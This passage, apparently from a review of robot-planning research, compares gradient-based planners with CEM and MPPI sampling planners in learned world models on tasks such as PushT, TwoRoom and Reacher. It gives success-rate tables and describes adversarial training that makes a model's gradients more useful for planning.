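The gradient planner had a fiftieth of the budget and a step size that nobody had tuned, so this says little about gradients in general. Fu and Ning's gradient planner made 100 steps with Adam on a single plan and succeeded in 85% of PushT episodes with the same type of model. They also varied the number of samples per round for CEM and MPPI, from 1 to 256, with 30 rounds each. Their gradient planner uses 300 units, which falls between CEM with 8 samples per round (240 units) and CEM with 16 (480 units):

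| Task | Gradient, 300 units | CEM, 240 units | CEM, 480 units | CEM, 7,680 units | MPPI, 7,680 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 85% | 56% | 74% | 87% | 61% |
| Cube | 59% | 55% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| TwoRoom | 41% | 57% | 68% | 78% | 95% |
| Reacher | 77% | 65% | 72% | 85% | 73% |

At a small budget, gradient steps clearly do better than CEM on PushT and seem to do slightly better on Reacher, while the difference on Cube could be chance. CEM may do better at this budget with fewer rounds, because with 8 samples it fits each Gaussian to only two elites. With 7,680 units, CEM matches or beats gradient steps on every task. CEM does better at every budget shown on TwoRoom, where a single plan that follows the gradient can easily get stuck at the wall.

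More starting plans may solve that problem. Sommer and Schilling's gradient planner starts from at least 100 plans. It uses 9,000 units by Cai and colleagues' accounting, the same as the CEM and MPPI planners in the same test. With LeWM, the gradient planner reached 95% of the nearby goals on TwoRoom, compared with 84% for CEM and 71% for MPPI. On Cube, CEM and the gradient planner each succeeded in 74% of episodes. On Reacher, CEM scored 80% and the gradient planner 66% when the arm had to get within 0.05 radians of its target.

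The ranking also depends on the score. Sommer and Schilling trained a network to estimate the number of steps to the goal and used this estimate instead of latent distance. With the same model and budgets, CEM then fell to 63% on the strict version of Reacher and the gradient planner rose to 72%, which reversed their order.

Extra samples eventually stop helping. When Nguyen and colleagues varied CEM's budget from 60 to 30,000 rollouts, its success rate never exceeded 86% on TwoRoom, 68% on Cube or 76% on Reacher. Sommer and Schilling's own planner, RP1, is a small network that receives the current plan, its score and the gradient, and outputs a change to the plan. On nearby Cube goals, it succeeded in 93% of episodes with nine rollouts, compared with 80% for CEM with 9,000 rollouts and a learned score of the same kind. That count of nine excludes the network's earlier training on many simulated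 planning problems.

### Training the model for gradient planning

A gradient planner may also fail because the model's gradients are misleading. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by measuring the difference between real and predicted cost on 50 PointMaze problems. With DINO-WM, gradient descent lowered the predicted cost but hardly changed the real one, while CEM lowered both and left almost no gap. CEM's small gap may be specific to PointMaze, since CEM exploited DINO-WM's errors on Wall.

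Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of improving the model. The online method executes the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and adds the true outcomes to the training data. The adversarial method needs no simulator. It alters each recorded latent state and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the original next state anyway. The success rates on 50 problems per task, with replanning, were:

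| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online training | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Each gradient search took 100 steps on one plan and used 300 units, compared with 9,000 for CEM. Adversarial training made the predicted cost smoother around good plans, while online training left its shape almost unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that covering the states the planner visits isn't enough. The comparison with CEM is less controlled, because CEM used the original model and scored only the end of a plan, whereas the gradient planner also scored how near the plan came to the goal along the way. The gradient planner's six-point lead over CEM on PointMaze could also be chance, since the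 test had only 50 problems.

Training on a planner's own failures can work in other settings. Sommer and Schilling fine-tuned their models on episodes where the planner failed, then retrained RP1. Its success on nearby Cube goals rose from 93% to 95% with LeWM and from 85% to 93% with PLDM, another latent world model. The problem in that case was a specific false prediction about missed grasps, which new data can correct directly.

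Fu and Ning change the geometry of the latent space during the original training by adding a loss that makes the angle between two latent movements match the angle between the actions that caused them. On TwoRoom, this raised the success rate of their gradient planner from 41% to 71%, and of CEM with 128 samples per round from 77% to 95%. A cost that is easier to descend therefore seems to be easier to search by sampling too.

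The case for gradients is strongest when each action has many components. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with recordings of people wearing cameras, where each action is 48 numbers that change the body's position and joint angles. Over the longest horizon, 50 gradient steps ended closer to the target pose than CEM with 1,280 rollouts on the same original model, and adversarial training reduced the gradient planner's error further.
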